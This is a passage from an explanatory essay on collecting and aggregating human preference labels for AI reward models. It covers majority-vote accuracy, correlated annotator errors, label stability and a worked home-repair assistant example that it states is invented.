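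*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

The three terms cover five, four and three correct answers.

| Each person is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

Adding voters raises the accuracy of a majority vote quickly when people are usually right and slowly when they are barely better than chance, but lowers it when they are usually wrong. At 80% accuracy, the majority verdict of five people provides 0.68 bits, while single labels on five unrelated questions could provide 1.4 bits in total. Someone with many separate doubts may do better with single labels, but if a whole task depends on the label of one blue square, the vote is worth the extra labels.

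The figures also assume that people's mistakes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee this, because voters who never influence each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 76%. If their mistakes were independent across all the questions, a majority of five would be right 91% of the time, but it is actually right 80% of the time. Adding more people barely helps, because even a very large group would get nearly all the misleading questions wrong. With contrastive queries, the misleading questions may be the ones the asker needs answered.

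If every annotator sees the same AI suggestion, it can also lead them all to make the same error. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, points out that higher agreement may mean people place boundaries less arbitrarily, or that meaningful differences between them have disappeared. The agreement figure alone can't distinguish these explanations.

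A shared misreading does more harm than random noise because the asker can't detect it from the votes alone. If five people answer by tossing coins, they all agree only one time in 16, so the asker will usually see disagreement and suspect a problem. But if they all misread the question and sort by colour, they agree every time. An asker who assumes that each person has an independent 5% chance of being wrong will then multiply the odds in favour of the wrong rule by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. An asker who knew that they were sorting by colour could translate their answers without losing information, but finding this out requires some examples whose intended labels are already settled.

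### A hundred questions about an assistant

Suppose a team is building an AI assistant that answers questions about home repairs. The team has several reward models that all predict people's ordinary choices well, but some seem to reward accuracy and others polish. To find out which to keep, the team prepares 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is more accurate and the other is better written. All the results below are invented.

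Before anyone labels the pairs, the team writes down its rule, which is to choose the answer with fewer factual errors and ignore length, tone and spelling. One member records the intended label for each pair with a reason, such as "B recommends mixing bleach and vinegar". Another applies the rule separately, and the two discuss any pair they disagree on. The team also makes the accurate answer the longer one in half of the pairs. Otherwise, annotators who liked short answers might seem to be judging accuracy.

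The team then pilots the wording on ten spare pairs. Some people are asked "Which answer is better?" and others "Which answer has fewer factual errors?" Afterwards, they all explain what they were judging. The team also finds that some of them can't check the facts, so it adds the relevant page of a repair manual to each pair.

Five new people now each label all 100 pairs independently. For 64 pairs, at least four people choose the intended answer, and for eight, at least four choose the other one. They split three to two on the remaining 28.

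Some of the apparent agreement may be luck, since five people tossing coins would split at least four to one 37.5% of the time. The team therefore picks pairs at random from every group to repeat: four of the 64, four of the eight and 12 of the 28. The same five people label these 20 pairs again two weeks later, because a shorter gap could make them look more consistent than they are. Two studies reviewed in *Consistency is Key* compared intervals and found that consistency fell as the gap grew. Most of the reviewed studies that made the interval clear repeated items within the same session.

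The team counts a pair as stable if at least four of the five people repeat their answers. This test is rough, because people with settled views who slip 5% of the time would pass it on 93% of pairs, and people answering by coin toss would pass it on 19%. All four repeated pairs from the first group are stable, as are three of the four from the second and five of the 12 that had split. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives the following estimates.

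| Outcome | Pairs | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and intended | 64 | Uses the label |
| Agreed but unintended | 6 | Sets the label aside and looks for the cause |
| Stably split | 12 | Identifies the different readings and decides between them |
| Wavering | 18 | Clarifies the pair, asks more people or drops it |

The estimates show how many pairs of each kind to expect, but not which pairs are which. The team would have to repeat the other 16 split pairs, or ask people for their reasons, before deciding what to do with each.

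In *Consistency is Key*, 40% of the 200 texts were high on both agreement and stability, 36.5% were low on both, 14.5% were high only on stability, and 9% were high only on agreement. Sorting by these two measures alone leaves out the asker's intention, so it would count the first two outcomes in the table as equally straightforward. Chew and colleagues give an imaginary example of the second outcome. Two annotators read the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, and both label it "unverifiable" on two occasions, although the correct label is "false".

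In the repair questions, one of the pairs where annotators agreed on the unintended answer is about wiring a cooker. The terse answer gives the right cable thickness and the polished one gives the wrong one, but none of the five annotators is an electrician. The team can show a new group the table of cable sizes instead of asking more people like the first five. If the new group chooses the terse answer, the first group lacked knowledge. If the new group also chooses the polished answer, the team should check its own label, then consider whether the rule leaves out something people reasonably care about.

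One of the stably split pairs consists of two answers about replacing a light fitting. The first gets a trivial date wrong, while the second has no false statements but doesn't mention switching off the power. Three people choose the second because they don't count an omission as a factual error, and two choose the first because they do. More votes would show how common each reading is, but the team would still have to decide whether omissions count. It can then add its decision to the instructions and test them on new pairs.

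People are likely to waver when both answers contain a small mistake and neither is clearly worse. Removing one of the mistakes may be enough to make the pair usable. More labels will also help if people are right more than half the time, but at 55% accuracy five votes are only slightly better than one. For this situation, Bıyık and colleagues propose to stop asking when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify asking it. The team should report how many pairs it drops, because dropping them will make agreement look better.

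### When the asker has not decided

Better annotators couldn't solve the light fitting case. The team hadn't thought about omissions when it wrote the rule, so the annotators had no settled intention to match. Without a correct answer there is no error rate *e*, and the formula for the value of a label doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about elections. If voters haven't settled whether they are choosing the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences, it is unclear what would make their decision correct.

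The query was still worth asking because it exposed a gap in the specification, the team's account of what the assistant should do. The annotators' answers and reasons can help the team fill that gap. For instance, they may show that many users would feel misled if the assistant omitted a warning. But they are evidence about what those people want or expect, and the team remains responsible for the decision.

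The team will find some gaps in its labeling rules before it pays for any labels. A member who can't work out the intended label should write "undecided" instead of guessing, to mark a possible gap. Disagreement between two members applying the same rule also suggests one. Members can also label some pairs twice, two weeks apart, since their own intentions may change.

Settling one question may leave others open. Huang and colleagues describe people sorting web pages about travel who decided separately about photography, rental cars and medical tourism. In their mathematical model, the number of extra questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of undecided groups. The home-repair team might likewise decide that omitted warnings count as errors and still not know whether the assistant should explain a risky job or recommend an electrician. Grouping the undecided pairs by the choice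 they raise lets the team make each decision once.

If the team adopts the majority's view as its new rule, it can't use the old votes to measure how well people follow that rule, because the rule was chosen to match most of those votes. To test this, the team needs to write down the intended labels for new pairs before collecting votes on them.

### Average the answers, keep them all or make a rule

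Someone who collects several answers to one question must also decide how to record them. Gruber and colleagues distinguish three kinds of label: a single category, a probability for each category, and a distribution over those probabilities. A three-to-two vote for A could be recorded as "A" or "60% A". A distribution can also show how uncertain the 60% is. If every true share of votes for A was equally plausible beforehand, three votes out of five give a 95% range of about 22% to 88%, while 60 out of 100 give about 50% to 69%.

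Averaging works well when people share a standard but apply it inconsistently. If ten people estimate how serious an error is, their average estimate will usually be closer to the shared standard than one person's estimate. Averaging makes less sense when people have firm views that conflict. Suppose 60% of annotators want a safety warning in every answer and 40% want none. An assistant that added warnings to a random 60% of its answers would match the average but satisfy neither group.

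Keeping the distribution of labels preserves disagreement, which is useful if the goal is to predict how different people will react, or if the assistant can adapt to each user. Training on the distribution can also help. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Peterson and others in which image classifiers trained this way performed better on unfamiliar kinds of data. However, a distribution preserves careless mistakes too, and it reflects only the people who answered. The asker should therefore try to separate mistakes from stable differences before treating a 60–40 split as a fact about what people think.

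A rule is better when the assistant has to behave in one way and the team has good grounds for choosing that way. If the team decides that instructions for electrical work must mention switching off the power, a majority who prefer shorter answers shouldn't overturn that decision. The rule will sometimes override a reasonable reading, so the team should record its reasons and keep the original votes. It should also check that annotators can apply the rule, because people who know a rule may still judge by appearance.

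Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a set of labels looks more like noisy measurements of one shared truth or of several individual truths. The result could help whoever collects the labels decide whether to average them or keep them separate. It can't show whether they should want a shared truth or individual ones, so choosing a rule still requires deciding what the assistant is for.
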